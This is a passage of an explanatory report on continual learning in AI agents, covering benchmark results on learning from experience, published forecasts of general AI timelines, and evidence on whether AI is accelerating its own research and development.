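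Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, used longer series of tasks. In one, an agent answered 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, and halfway through the researchers renamed parts of it. An agent that learned the labels would need fewer searches, but it also had to notice when its knowledge went out of date. The main score compares each system with a copy of itself that starts afresh every time:

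gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in view. The test used models from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

Dedicated memory programs generally did no better than keeping the full history, and the most expensive, at almost $63 per run, gained only 8.6%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory, though with GPT-5.4 one memory program gained about as much (20.2% against 20.1%). Agents often stuck to early mistakes despite feedback. Some made almost all their gains while conditions stayed the same, and lost the benefit when conditions changed.

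Given this evidence, the charge of learning "essentially nothing" is too strong for agents that keep records, but a weaker version still holds. Nobody has shown an agent whose knowledge keeps growing over months of varied work. The series in *Continual Learning Bench* contained only tens of problems each. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tests agents with fixed weights on long sequences of office-style work, also concludes that continual learning remains a key challenge.

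Other methods update the weights after deployment. *CLaaS* (2026) trains a model on feedback from its own use and replays stored experiences to limit forgetting. Asawa and colleagues did not test such methods, so their results don't show how well this approach could work.

The complaint that people manage the learning is harder to dismiss. Physical Intelligence's π∗₀.₆ improved through practice, but the company arranged the practice and the training. Huang and colleagues chose which simple tasks would prepare their agents for each harder one. Even in Aw and colleagues' age-ordered training, the researchers picked the single task. In the 2026 design, System M would have to make these choices.

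### How soon researchers expect success

Dupoux, LeCun and their co-author think that fully autonomous learning across many situations is "probably decades away". In September 2026, LeCun also told the French magazine Alliancy that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. The three researchers' forecast is the closest to one about human-like learning, but it has no date or probability, so it will be hard to prove wrong.

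Most other forecasts are about performance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The definition requires the AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It does not require a robot, so a system trained on trillions of words would count if it met this standard. The institute has warned that recent results suggest its median expert underestimates progress.

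Forecasts about AI can depend as much on how the question is worded as on what the respondents know. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could fully take over every occupation by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view. The survey also predates most of the systems in the earlier sections.

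Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected much faster progress. In July 2026 their combined estimates were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a general one. The weaker definition requires the system to master an old video game within 100 hours of play, which is an unusual limit on experience. The stronger one includes a physical task, assembling a model car. Neither requires a system to learn everything from only as much experience as a person has.

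The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement. His forecast calls for some caution because his company sells AI systems. It is also about automating research, which an AI could conceivably do without learning the way a child does.

### Could AI speed up its own development?

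If Clark is right, the work could take less time than the decades Dupoux and colleagues expect. They say the scientific community plays the part of evolution in machine learning today, as researchers try designs, publish results and keep what works. AI agents that did this research could run the outer loop much faster than people can.

Some evidence suggests that this has started. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the September ones.

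Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that found a similar gap in software, where AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%.

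Judgement may be another bottleneck. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, and newer models may do better. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether such agents carry anything over from one research task to the next, which matters because a researcher who forgot every project would be slow to develop good judgement.

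Overall progress has been fast, but it does not yet show a sustained acceleration from AI-assisted research. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, even as developers began using AI far more. This is only moderate evidence against a speed-up, because AI help may have offset the increasing difficulty of the problems.

The research that Dupoux and colleagues want would probably benefit less from AI agents than most research would, because agents cannot speed up a real robot's experience. Agents could build the fast, realistic simulators that the outer loop needs, but researchers would then have to check whether what the machines learned in simulation still works in real homes.
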